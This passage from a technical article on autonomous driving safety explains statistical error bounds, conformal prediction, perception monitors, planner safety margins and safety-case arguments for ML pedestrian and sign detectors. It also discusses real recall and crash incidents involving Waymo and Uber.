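4. **Calculate a bound for each leaf.** The engineers run the detector on held-out cases that represent normal operation, count the errors in each leaf and calculate an upper confidence bound, u_quality. This bound covers both model fit and input quality.
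5. **Estimate scope compliance.** The software checks the location, for example, or compares current images with the training data. The probability of being out of scope is u_scope.
6. **Combine the two.** The total bound is 1 − (1 − u_quality)(1 − u_scope).

The formula in step 6 follows from a worst-case assumption. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume that out-of-scope outputs are never correct, although some may be. The probability of a correct output is then at least (1 − u_quality)(1 − u_scope), and the probability of an error is at most 1 minus that product.

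In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel illustrate the result with a model that detects a speed limit sign. At 99.99% confidence, the bound on the probability of error is 0.2% at a location in Germany in dry weather and 1.7% at the same location in rain. It rises to 100% for GPS coordinates in New York, which is outside the model's scope.

### How many cases a bound needs

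If the true error rate in a leaf is u, the probability of seeing no error in n independent cases is (1 − u)ⁿ. The upper bound at 99.9% confidence is the value of u that makes this probability 0.001:

u = 1 − 0.001^(1/n).

For 1,000 error-free cases, this gives 0.69%. Adding a 2% chance of being out of scope raises the total to 1 − 0.9931 × 0.98, or about 2.7%. Most of that comes from the chance of being out of scope, which more test cases in the leaf would not reduce, so they could never bring the total below 2%.

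When there are errors, the bound comes from the binomial distribution in the same way:

| Cases in the leaf | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1.3% |
| 6.9 million | 0 | 0 | 0.0001% |

A bound of one in a million therefore needs about 6.9 million error-free cases in a single leaf. If the shuttle met one new pedestrian a minute in those conditions, day and night, collecting that many cases would take 13 years. Wrappers are practical for bounds of around 1% or 0.1%, and a system that needs much rarer failures must also rely on other safeguards.

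The 99.9% confidence also applies to each leaf separately. In a tree with 50 leaves, the probability that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 5%. To keep this probability at 0.1% for the whole tree, the engineers would need 99.998% confidence in each leaf, which raises the bound for 1,000 error-free cases from 0.69% to 1.1%.

### Estimating scope compliance

A location check is simple, but it cannot detect the first snow of winter. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes an uncertainty estimate based on statistical distance. The researchers corrupted German traffic sign images with effects such as blur and fog, and formed 1,500 batches of 50 images on which the model did progressively worse. For each batch, they measured how far the network's features were from those of the training data. They then fitted a curve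 that converts this distance into an uncertainty between 0 and 1.

Ten batches of ordinary traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1. For a person detector, batches of familiar photographs scored 0.01 to 0.15, and street scenes from another dataset scored 0.43 to 0.47. The method clearly separated the datasets in both tests, but each test changed the whole image collection. One person in a carnival costume would barely change the average of a 50-image batch. A batch also takes 1.7 s to fill at 30 frames a second, and the shuttle travels 13 m in that time.

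Using the score as u_scope causes further problems. The curve predicts the model's error rate under blur and fog, which the decision tree may already have counted. The familiar photographs also had an average score of 0.06, which combines with a leaf bound of 0.69% to give a total of 6.5% when nothing is unusual. The score has no confidence bound, so the leaf's 99.9% confidence does not apply to the total.

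### Pooling frames of a traffic sign

A vehicle sees most objects more than once. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used these repeated views to improve both the classification and the bound on its probability of error. They took 1,307 image series from cars approaching German traffic signs and added nine kinds of degradation, such as rain, haze and a steamed-up lens, in combinations drawn from real weather records and street locations. They used separate series for training, calibration and testing.

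A majority vote over the frames so far reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. To bound the error of the vote, the new wrapper gives its decision tree four extra factors: the share of frames whose answer matches the vote, the number of frames, the number of different answers, and the summed certainty of the matching frames.

The table compares this method with simpler ways of estimating the uncertainty of the vote. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the actual outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer), so lower is better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from estimates below the observed error rate.

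| Uncertainty of the vote | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the latest frame | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all frames' estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Highest estimate of any frame | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Lowest estimate of any frame | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the estimates was by far the most overconfident method, because errors tend to last from one frame to the next. For ten frames that are each wrong 7.89% of the time, the product would be about one in 100 billion, but the vote was wrong in 3.69% of cases.

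The time-series wrapper gave its lowest bound, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, to 65.9% of cases. The original wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to just over half as many cases. However, the calibration images came from only 392 recorded series, each reused 28 times with different degradations. If the model got either all or none of the images in a series right, 392 error-free series would support a bound of only 1.7%. The bound the data support is probably between 0.72% and 1.7%, because the degradations varied. Groß and colleagues kept all images within the intended scope and left out the scope model, so the experiment tests only the tree.

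### Softening the edges of the tree

A decision tree's output can change abruptly when its input barely changes. In an example from the slides for a study of simulated pedestrian detection, moving the pedestrian from a distance of 11.450 to 11.451 raises the estimated probability of error from 16% to 43%. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) tried five smoother alternatives in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. They used about 1.2 million simulated cases to build the wrappers, 400,000 to calibrate them and another 400,000 to test them. The weather in the calibration and test cases was drawn from ten years of German records.

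A random forest, which averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 against 0.122). The other four alternatives scored worse, at 0.136 to 0.163. Overconfidence was less than 0.000001 for the single tree but between 0.06 and 0.11 for the alternatives, which seems to rule them out for safety use.

Part of that rise may come from how overconfidence is measured. An analyst groups cases with the same estimate and compares that estimate with the group's error rate. A single tree produces a few dozen large groups, but a smooth method can give almost every case its own estimate. A group of one has an error rate of 0% or 100%, so every error looks like overconfidence. The results fit this explanation, because nearly the whole Brier score of the smoothest methods counts as poor calibration. Sorting the estimates into equal bins first would show whether this explanation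 is right. Until then, the single tree is the safer choice, and its jumps are mainly a problem for a planner that reacts to every change in the bound.

A more important limitation for the shuttle is that the study's quality factors included the pedestrian's distance and type, which the simulator supplied even when the detector had missed the pedestrian. A real vehicle would not have these values for a pedestrian it failed to detect. The engineers could bound the rate of missed pedestrians using factors that describe the whole scene, such as rain and light, but that bound would be much less specific.

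### Blood cells

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies wrappers outside driving, to flow cytometry, in which a machine shines lasers on blood cells one at a time and records their light signals. Small neural networks identified four types of cell in samples from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measurements per sample. The wrappers bounded the error for each cell at 99% confidence, and the researchers added up these bounds to get a range for the share of each type. For example, if a network assigns 10,000 cells to a type with an error bound of 2% and classifies 50,000 others as not of that type with a bound of 0.5%, the true number of cells of that type should be between 9,800 and 10,250.

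The ranges usually contained the true share and were wider for samples where the network was further off. In some samples they were too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suggest that this may be because cells from the same blood sample are not independent. The calibration data had 2.3 million cells from only 33 donors.

The wide ranges or large errors in three samples had different causes. In one sample, the network seemed to be right and the manual labels wrong. In another, two cell populations overlapped, so only a new sample or different markers could separate them. In the third, the network was wrong and a manual check could correct it. Experts found these causes by looking at plots of the uncertain cells, because the bound did not distinguish them.

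### A different guarantee from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also offers a statistical guarantee for any model, but it outputs a set of answers. The basic version, as in the software library *PUNCC*, works like this for a classifier:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits, such as 1 minus the probability that the detector gives to that class.
2. Calculate the score of the correct class for each held-out case. With 999 cases and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score.
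3. For a new input, output every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85. If the detector outputs 0.7 for "pedestrian", 0.2 for "cyclist" and 0.1 for "background", the scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and the set is "pedestrian or cyclist". The planner would brake for either, so this set is as useful as a single answer.

| | Uncertainty wrapper | Conformal prediction |
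|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The confidence level | The share of sets that must contain the true answer |
| Output | One answer and a bound on its probability of error | A set of answers |
| Guarantee | With 99.9% confidence, the error rate in this leaf is below the bound | At least 95% of sets contain the true answer, averaged over all inputs and calibration sets |
| Assumption | Independent, representative cases in each leaf | Exchangeable cases, meaning that their order carries no information |

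The conformal guarantee holds on average, so it can be met even when the sets often miss the true answer in a dangerous condition. If 10% of frames are foggy, sets that contain the true answer 98% of the time in clear air and 68% of the time in fog still meet the 95% target. A wrapper with a leaf for fog would report the difference.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. For sets of answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to individual inputs and came closest to the target in different conditions. The shuttle's engineers should therefore choose based on the kind of output the planner can use.

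Both guarantees fail if operating conditions move away from the calibration data. Robust conformal prediction tolerates some change, but only if the statistical distance from the calibration data stays below a preset limit (*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, 2025). The engineers would have to justify that limit for weather they have not yet recorded.

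Standards bodies have not decided which guarantee a developer should offer. ISO/IEC's technical specification on measuring uncertainty in AI systems, TS 25223, was still at an early drafting stage in May 2026. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* project is contributing to it.

### When the bound is wrong

Dependence between cases causes the largest error in the bound. Suppose the 1,000 error-free cases in a leaf are video frames of 20 pedestrians, 50 frames each. If the detector either finds a person in every frame or misses them in every frame, there are only 20 independent cases, and the bound is 29% instead of 0.69%. The engineers should count encounters rather than frames unless they can show that errors vary within an encounter.

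The held-out cases must also represent the mix of conditions inside each leaf. Suppose a "rain" leaf has an error rate of 1% in light rain and 10% in heavy rain. If 10% of its calibration cases are from heavy rain, its average error rate is 1.9%. In a winter when heavy rain makes up half the cases, the average rises to 5.5%, although the rain sensor works and the shuttle has not left its route. Kläs adds that test data always come from the past. In 2017 alone, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs.

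Errors in measuring the quality factors are harmless if the same sensor made the same errors during calibration, because the leaf's error rate then includes their effect. They matter when the calibration data have perfect weather labels from a simulator or an annotator but the vehicle relies on an error-prone rain sensor. If the model's error rate is 0.2% in dry weather and 1.7% in rain, and one in ten of the sensor's "dry" readings is wrong, the model's error rate across all "dry" readings rises to 0.35%.

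Even a correct bound applies to a group of cases as a whole, not to each case in it. A leaf for dry daylight might contain 10,000 pedestrians, one of them in a carnival costume. If the detector misses only that person, the error rate is 0.01%, but for anyone in that costume it could be 100%. Rain, light and distance don't indicate clothing, so the wrapper gives the same low bound for everyone in the leaf. The engineers can add softmax confidence or ensemble disagreement as a quality factor, and the tree will use it if it helps predict errors in the training cases. But if those cases include no costumes, the tree cannot learn whether the factor predicts errors on people wearing them.

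### Updating the estimates from field data

A wrapper's bounds stay fixed after calibration. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) instead propose updating error rates while the system is in use. They divide the ODD into situations, such as "rain, night", and count successes and failures in each. If the vehicle estimates an 80% probability of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather. As in evidential classification, r successes in n cases give an estimated success rate of (r + 1)/(n + 2) and a vacuity, or remaining uncertainty, of 2/(n + 2).

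Herd and colleagues tested the idea on a person detector and a public set of labelled driving images. Over all conditions, the detector found 65% of people, with almost no remaining uncertainty. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 out of 22, which gives an estimate of 25% and an uncertainty of 0.083. They treat this mainly as a reason to test more. But if the 22 cases are independent, they already show a serious weakness, because a detector with a true rate of 65% would do this badly in fewer than one in 10,000 samples of 22.

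A wrapper might have hidden the high miss rate in fog. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration cases per leaf, so these 22 cases would have had to share a leaf with others. If the tree had merged them with the 375 people in images of rainy nights, 42% of whom the detector missed, the leaf's miss rate would have been 44%, far below the 77% in fog. An analyst should therefore list the conditions that a tree has merged for lack of data and restrict or test them separately.

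Estimates for situations with few cases are also sensitive to wrong labels. Herd and colleagues moved cases from clear days into other situations and concluded that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations without creating false precision, but their own formulas suggest otherwise for rare conditions. If 1% of the 4,242 clear-day cases were mislabeled "fog at dawn or dusk", the estimated success rate for that situation would double to about 51%, and the remaining uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03.

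The method also gives old observations the same weight as new ones. If the shuttle has 10,000 past cases with a 1% failure rate and a scratched lens raises the rate to 5%, the estimate after 1,000 more cases is only 1.4%. The experiment used labelled images, but a shuttle in service has no labels. The shuttle can count a missed pedestrian as a failure only after another sensor or a person notices the miss.

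## Choosing the mitigation for each cause

A high miss rate in fog, or a warning that a pedestrian may be closer than reported, leads to two decisions. Engineers decide over weeks or months what to change in the design, while the planner decides within a fraction of a second how to react to the object ahead. Engineers need to know the cause of the uncertainty to choose a repair. The planner can usually ignore the cause, because a collision does the same harm whether the distance estimate was noisy or badly learned.

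### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | Add a sensor | Fewer missed people in fog, including drives with one sensor dirty or dead |
| Ambiguous input | Exclude the condition from the ODD | The shuttle recognises the condition and stops in time on new drives |
| Ambiguous input | Ask a question that the input can answer | Annotators agree on the same images, and the planner can still act on the answer |
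| Too little data | Collect more from the same source | Errors fall on drives kept out of training |
| Missing conditions | Collect data from another place or season, or stage the scene | Errors fall on further examples of the condition, also kept out of training |
| Models that share an error | Use different training data or designs | The second model finds most of the people that the first one misses |
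| Labels that share an error | Have a second team correct them | Errors fall when measured against test labels that the second team also corrected |
| Wrong reaction to a correct warning | Change the planner | The vehicle stops in replays of the same events |

Changing the question the detector answers can make the shuttle drive worse. When the detector confuses pedestrians with cyclists, it can report only whether a person is present without making the driving worse. But if it reports only whether an upright object is present, the shuttle brakes for every post.

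Retraining can make a detector fail on cases it used to handle, so the engineers should run the old and new detectors on the same encounters and count the detections gained and lost. Suppose the new detector finds 8 pedestrians that the old one missed and misses 1 that the old one found. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a result at least this good would occur 2% of the time.

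When the cause is missing conditions, the repair has to be tested on more than the examples that prompted it. In six incidents in April 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis drove past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The report attributes the defect to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. New training images might improve recognition but would not correct the priorities.

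Errors shared by two models are easy to detect. Suppose two detectors each miss 50 of 1,000 pedestrians. If their errors are independent, they should both miss only two or three of the same people. If they both miss 25 of the same people, the second detector removes half of the first one's misses instead of 95%. Correcting the labels should at first raise the old detector's measured error rate, because mistakes that matched the old labels now count as errors.

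The last row of the table is easy to forget when the investigation starts with the learned component. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. More training images of floods would not have corrected that reaction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo narrowed the operating conditions the same day, through weather controls and map changes, while it worked on a final remedy. Narrowing the ODD is often the quickest repair because engineers can do it before they know the cause.

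### Setting the speed from total uncertainty

The shuttle's detector estimates that a pedestrian is 18 m away. Noise contributes a standard deviation of 1 m and gaps in training contribute another 1 m. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is √2 m, or about 1.41 m. The planner subtracts three standard deviations from the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, this leaves about a 0.1% chance that the pedestrian is closer than the planner assumes.

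With a reaction time t and a deceleration a, the highest speed from which the shuttle can stop within a distance d is

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad).

| Uncertainty included | Standard deviation | Distance after the margin | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18 m | 9.0 m/s |
| Noise only | 1 m | 15 m | 8.1 m/s |
| Noise and gaps in training | 1.41 m | 13.8 m | 7.7 m/s |

A planner that accounts only for noise would continue at 8 m/s, since 15 m is slightly more than the 14.7 m it needs. If it also accounts for the uncertainty from gaps in training, it must slow to about 7.7 m/s. That speed would be the same if all the variance came from noise, or all of it from gaps in training.

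Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty helps engineers decide what to improve. Halving either standard deviation would leave 14.65 m, almost exactly enough for 8 m/s, but halving the aleatoric one requires a better sensor, while halving the epistemic one requires better training data.

If the shuttle is already travelling at 8 m/s when the estimate arrives, and the person really is 13.8 m away, it will hit them at about 2.3 m/s even if it brakes at once. The shuttle therefore has to slow down when it enters the fog, before any pedestrian appears.

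In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) describe two basic designs in which the immediate response again does not depend on the cause of the uncertainty. An uncertainty supervisor receives one value and the uncertainty that it is wrong in the dangerous direction, and substitutes a worst-case value if that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A safety margin selector receives the uncertainty for every possible value and picks one that is just safe enough, like the shuttle described above. In both designs, the threshold can be fixed or depend on the situation.

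They simulated commercial vehicles following each other at 60 to 80 km/h, with a learned component that estimates the grip of the leading vehicle's tyres. Underestimating the grip is dangerous, because the leader can then brake harder than the follower expects. These are the average gaps required with a reaction time of 0.1 s:

| Design | Fixed threshold | Threshold depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
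| Always assume the best possible grip | 14.7 m | – |
| One uncertainty figure for all situations | 13.7 m | – |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 12.3 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m | 10.4 m |

Passing on the whole distribution instead of one value accounts for the largest single step, about 2 m of the total 4.3 m. With a reaction time of 0.8 s, the best design shortened the gap by 13%, compared with 29% here.

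The simulation optimistically assumes that the component has an exact model of its own error distribution. The threshold was one in a million, or one in 100,000 with a human supervising. An uncertainty wrapper would need about 6.9 million error-free cases in a single leaf to support the one-in-a-million threshold.

Groß and colleagues also do not specify how errors at successive moments depend on each other. At ten estimates a second, a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous error per estimate gives a 3.5% chance of at least one per hour if the errors are independent. If every error instead lasts the whole hour, the chance per hour is still one in a million, but a vehicle with an error follows too closely for the entire hour.

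### When a second look helps

Information about the cause of the uncertainty is useful when the planner could wait for more frames, because noise that varies from frame to frame averages out, while a gap in training affects every frame.

Suppose the whole 1.41 m standard deviation comes from one cause, and the planner averages the current frame with the next three. This takes 0.1 s at 30 frames a second, and the shuttle moves 0.8 m closer, to an estimated 17.2 m. If the cause is independent noise, the standard deviation halves and subtracting the margin leaves 15.1 m, so the shuttle can keep its speed. If the cause is a gap in training, the standard deviation stays the same and subtracting the margin leaves 13.0 m, so waiting has only brought the shuttle closer.

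Fog complicates this because it can spoil all four frames in the same way. The planner would also need separate estimates that had passed the retraining tests. A safer default is to start slowing down and look again in the meantime.

Uber's test car that struck Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had a feature that NTSB, the US agency that investigated the crash, calls action suppression. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The operator got no alert when the delay began. The car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg, and at that speed it would cover about 20 m in one second. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before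 impact.

Watching the pedestrian for longer had not helped either. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but Fortune (2019) reports from the investigation that the design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", an omission that more frames could not correct. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as the car's limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

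### Reacting to conditions

A vehicle can also base its caution on the driving conditions, which it can often measure before any pedestrian appears. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance turn the hazard analysis of their automated parking system into a risk estimate based on such conditions. Each event in the fault tree becomes a node in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each node. Where two causes must occur together, the network multiplies their probabilities. Where either is enough, it calculates the probability that at least one occurs. For example, if fog hides a pedestrian with probability 0.10 and glare does so independently with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one hides the pedestrian is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145.

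Experts fill in the initial tables, and simulated drives can refine them. Other nodes represent the completeness of the training data, the spread from Monte Carlo dropout and the adequacy of testing. On the road, the vehicle feeds the current weather, lighting and speed into the network, which returns an updated confidence with a variance. An analyst can trace a drop in confidence back to the hazard analysis, which is harder with a neural network's own uncertainty score.

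The inputs need scrutiny, though. The measure of data completeness is the share of samples that show a relevant scenario. Five foggy images out of 100 therefore score the same as 5,000 out of 100,000, although a detector would learn far more about fog from the second set. The operating limits learned from simulated drives also conflict. With the other conditions equal, one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, and another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h when there is little rain. Even if the first rule was meant to stop where the second begins, the vehicle would be allowed to drive at 40 or 60 km/h but not at 50. The researchers demonstrated the method in the CARLA driving simulator but did not measure whether it prevented collisions.

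Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used an object detector's mistakes to learn the conditions in which it is unreliable. They ran a public detector on road images and recorded whether it missed anything, along with the weather, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. Their algorithm grouped the images by conditions and attached a readable rule to each group. The groups are fuzzy, so an image can belong partially to one.

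Two of the ten groups, certain dark city streets on clear nights and certain city streets on overcast days, proved unreliable. The researchers excluded both from the ODD, which removed 13% of the validation images. Each exclusion is defined by a single typical example, with values such as a brightness of 18.167 and a contrast score of 2.18, so someone still has to decide how close conditions must be to that example to be excluded.

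They then used the same rules as a run-time monitor inside the remaining domain. The abstract claims a better increase in safety than other monitors achieved. The results for hazardous misses, here a missed car straight ahead, do not support this. All figures are shares of the images:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy | 0 | 0.50% | 3.2% |
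| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazards that remained after the exclusions, though Salvi and colleagues argue, perhaps rightly, that little room for improvement was left. The monitor raised few false alarms because it seldom warned, while the neural network caught most of the hazards by warning about most images. The two kinds of miss should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%. With roughly 2,300 images, that is 9 to 13 hazardous misses, too few to rank the monitors closely.

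### Asking for help

A remote operator or a larger model may settle what the vehicle's own software cannot, but only if the answer arrives in time and changes what the vehicle does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, built a scheme called SIGMA around this condition. The vehicle can send questions to a vision-language model over a network:

1. The on-board detector flags objects whose confidence is below 0.8.
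2. The software draws plausible positions for the obstacles and plans a trajectory for each set.
3. It calculates how much cheaper these trajectories are, on average, than a plan that treats the obstacles conservatively. The cost covers deviation from the intended path and abrupt or forceful control.
4. It sends a question if the saving outweighs the cost and delay, and if the answer should arrive before the vehicle reaches the first obstacle that matters.

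For the shuttle, an estimated distance of 40 m to an object, with a standard deviation of 3 m, would not justify a question, because there is ample room to stop even after a margin of 9 m.

On a simulated 110 m route, SIGMA made two queries and a version that queried every 5 s made four, which is the basis of the reported 50% reduction. Average travel time over ten runs fell from 24.1 to 22.4 s. In a scenario with a slow vehicle ahead, it fell from 23.4 to 17.3 s because the answer allowed the car to overtake. With only one unknown object on the route, the fixed schedule was slightly faster.

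The idea is sound, but this version has three weaknesses as a safety measure. First, 39% of detections in the test of unfamiliar objects were too confident to be flagged, so confident errors never reach the planning step. Second, the position estimates come from a learned noise output like Kendall and Gal's, which does not account for gaps in training. In the 18 m example, such an estimate would leave 15 m and no reason to slow down. Third, the score measures savings. The simulated scenes vary where an object is but not what it is, and a scene that turns out worse than the conservative plan lowers the score. SIGMA is therefore mainly a way to avoid needless caution, and safety still depends on the on-board planner.

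Asking for help can also fail when many vehicles need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They treated these as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the requests formed a backlog and the delays added to congestion. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff who handle each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because some cars have to move before others can.

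Suppose 200 shuttles each send one help request an hour, and each request takes an operator 30 s. On average, fewer than two operators are busy. If a power cut makes every shuttle send a request every five minutes, the average rises to 20. Staffing based on an average day will therefore be too low on the day when the requests matter. Waymo responded to this problem by giving its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. This fits the principle that a vehicle should not ask for an answer that would change nothing.

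### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the engineers mistake ambiguity for a lack of data and spend three months collecting 50,000 more foggy images from the same camera. The new images reduce the uncertainty in their estimate that 30% of the shapes are pedestrians from about 6 percentage points to 0.4, but the detector still cannot distinguish the pedestrians from the other shapes. A thermal sensor, if its performance figures hold in fog, would have cut the number of pedestrians missed from 300 to 15 per 1,000 encounters.

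The reverse mistake is to attribute the failure to detect a person in a carnival costume to unavoidable noise. The operator then lowers the speed limit instead of collecting images of costumes. But a shuttle that classifies a person as background will not brake for them at any speed. The lower limit makes the collision less severe but does not prevent it, and the same error recurs with the next person in that costume.

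On the road, the consequences of the two mistakes differ more. A planner that treats noise as a gap in training slows down when a few more frames would have resolved the uncertainty, and the passengers lose some seconds. A planner that treats a gap as noise averages four frames and calculates that it has 15.1 m when the proper margin leaves 13.0 m. If the shuttle starts to brake only when the person is 13.0 m away, it hits them at about 3.2 m/s. When the cause is unclear, the planner should therefore assume that more frames will not help.

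The design has no such default because either wrong repair leaves the hazard in place. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how long the search for a repair can take. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company had identified a software issue that could make cars slow or stop for a bus and then continue. Waymo updated the software on 17 November, considered the fix sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts. Texas Tribune (2026) reports that in December Waymo was collecting data on Austin's school buses, apparently to improve how its cars recognised the signals. Such data would help if the cars had stopped detecting the signals, but not if they had recognised them and driven on.

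Small trials can help identify the cause before anyone pays for a full repair. The shuttle's engineers could plot a learning curve from their existing images to see whether errors in fog are still falling as images are added. They could also borrow a thermal camera and record with it alongside the existing camera for a few foggy days. If neither more images nor a thermal camera seems likely to help, they could check the labels and the planner's rules next. Until they find the cause, the operator can keep the shuttle out of fog.

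## Arguing and auditing uncertainty in the safety case

After repairing the detector and testing the repair, the engineers must still convince an assessor that the shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers. They do this with a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as evidence and a defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context.

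Uncertainty enters a safety case in three places. The detector's output may be wrong. The test evidence may be thin, since 300 crossings without a miss do not prove a miss rate of zero. The argument may be flawed even if the evidence is sound, for example if the engineers tested in summer but the claim covers the whole year. The detector's estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty apply only to its output.

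### Doubts about the argument

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the term "assurance uncertainty" for a lack of confidence in the evidence or the reasoning. They start from an ideal test of safety, which in simplified form is

Σ p(i) g(i) ≥ A.

Here p(i) is the probability of encountering input i within the operating conditions, g(i) is 1 if the output meets the safety requirement and 0 if not, and A is the lowest acceptable success rate. Nobody knows p(i) for a city street, so engineers count successes in a test set and give every case the same weight.

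The result is misleading if the mix of conditions in the test set differs from that in service, as with the uncertainty wrapper's "rain" leaf. Suppose dusk, when the shuttle's detector misses more pedestrians, makes up 2% of the 10,000 test encounters but 20% of encounters in service. A measured miss rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 1.4%, is then too low. Adding test encounters in the same proportions would narrow the interval but would not correct the estimate.

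To separate such doubts, Burton and Herd use a scale by Dow:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome | Will the detector miss the next pedestrian? |
| 2 | The probability of the outcome | Is the miss rate nearer 1.0% or 1.4%? |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Does the test set contain enough dusk? |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands what produces the outcome | What else makes the detector miss people? |

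Statistics can settle the first two levels, but the third and fourth depend increasingly on judgement, so an argument can be weak even when it reports a narrow confidence interval.

Burton and Herd then examine the context, the evidence and the inference behind each claim. One of their examples is a pedestrian detector with a monitor for out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, inputs. The context is doubtful because nobody can define unfamiliar inputs without first defining familiar ones. The evidence is doubtful because unfamiliar inputs are rare. The inference is doubtful because these inputs may cause only a small share of the errors, and then even a perfect monitor would hardly reduce the risk.

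They think the most serious doubt is whether the definition of a pedestrian can ever be complete. One of their remedies is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. That would work for objects in the shuttle's path, but not for a person at the kerb who is about to step out, because the planner has to treat that person differently from a post.

They conclude that a convincing argument is possible if engineers understand either the task and its environment or the model's behaviour well, but not if they understand neither. They advise starting in restricted conditions and widening them as evidence accumulates. This seems sound, but they did not try the method on a real detector, so it is unclear whether two assessors would grade the same argument alike.

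### What nobody thought to model

Some hazards are missing from the worksheet because nobody imagined them. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2020) put this kind of ignorance in a third category, ontological uncertainty. They illustrate it with a universe that seems to contain two planets. An observer can better estimate where the planets are likely to be by recording more of their positions. But if a third planet exists, the model is wrong, and the observer has to add the planet to it.

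Their driving example is a camera system whose designers planned only for cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of objects are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. The system outputs "none" for 4.5% of cars and pedestrians and for 70% of other objects, so other objects account for

0.07 / (0.0405 + 0.07) ≈ 63%

of the "none" outputs. (The published probabilities for other objects add up to only 0.9. Assigning the missing 0.1 to "none" would raise the share to 66%.) Reviewing images with that output is therefore a good way to find gaps in the model. It would not find the 20% of other objects that the system takes for a car or a pedestrian.

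The remedies differ too. For epistemic uncertainty, Gansch and Adee recommend observing further and refining the existing model. For ontological uncertainty, they recommend studying the environment more thoroughly, extending the model and observing after release. Redundant sensors and uncertainty warnings help less here, because their designers can build in only what they know.

The 10% is a guess about things nobody has listed, and Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between ontological and epistemic uncertainty is blurred. An unfamiliar costume is an epistemic problem if the team has costumes on its worksheet, but an ontological one if the team never thought of them. The category therefore depends more on what the team knows than on what the detector has learned. It is still useful because retraining the detector does not add missing rows to the worksheet.

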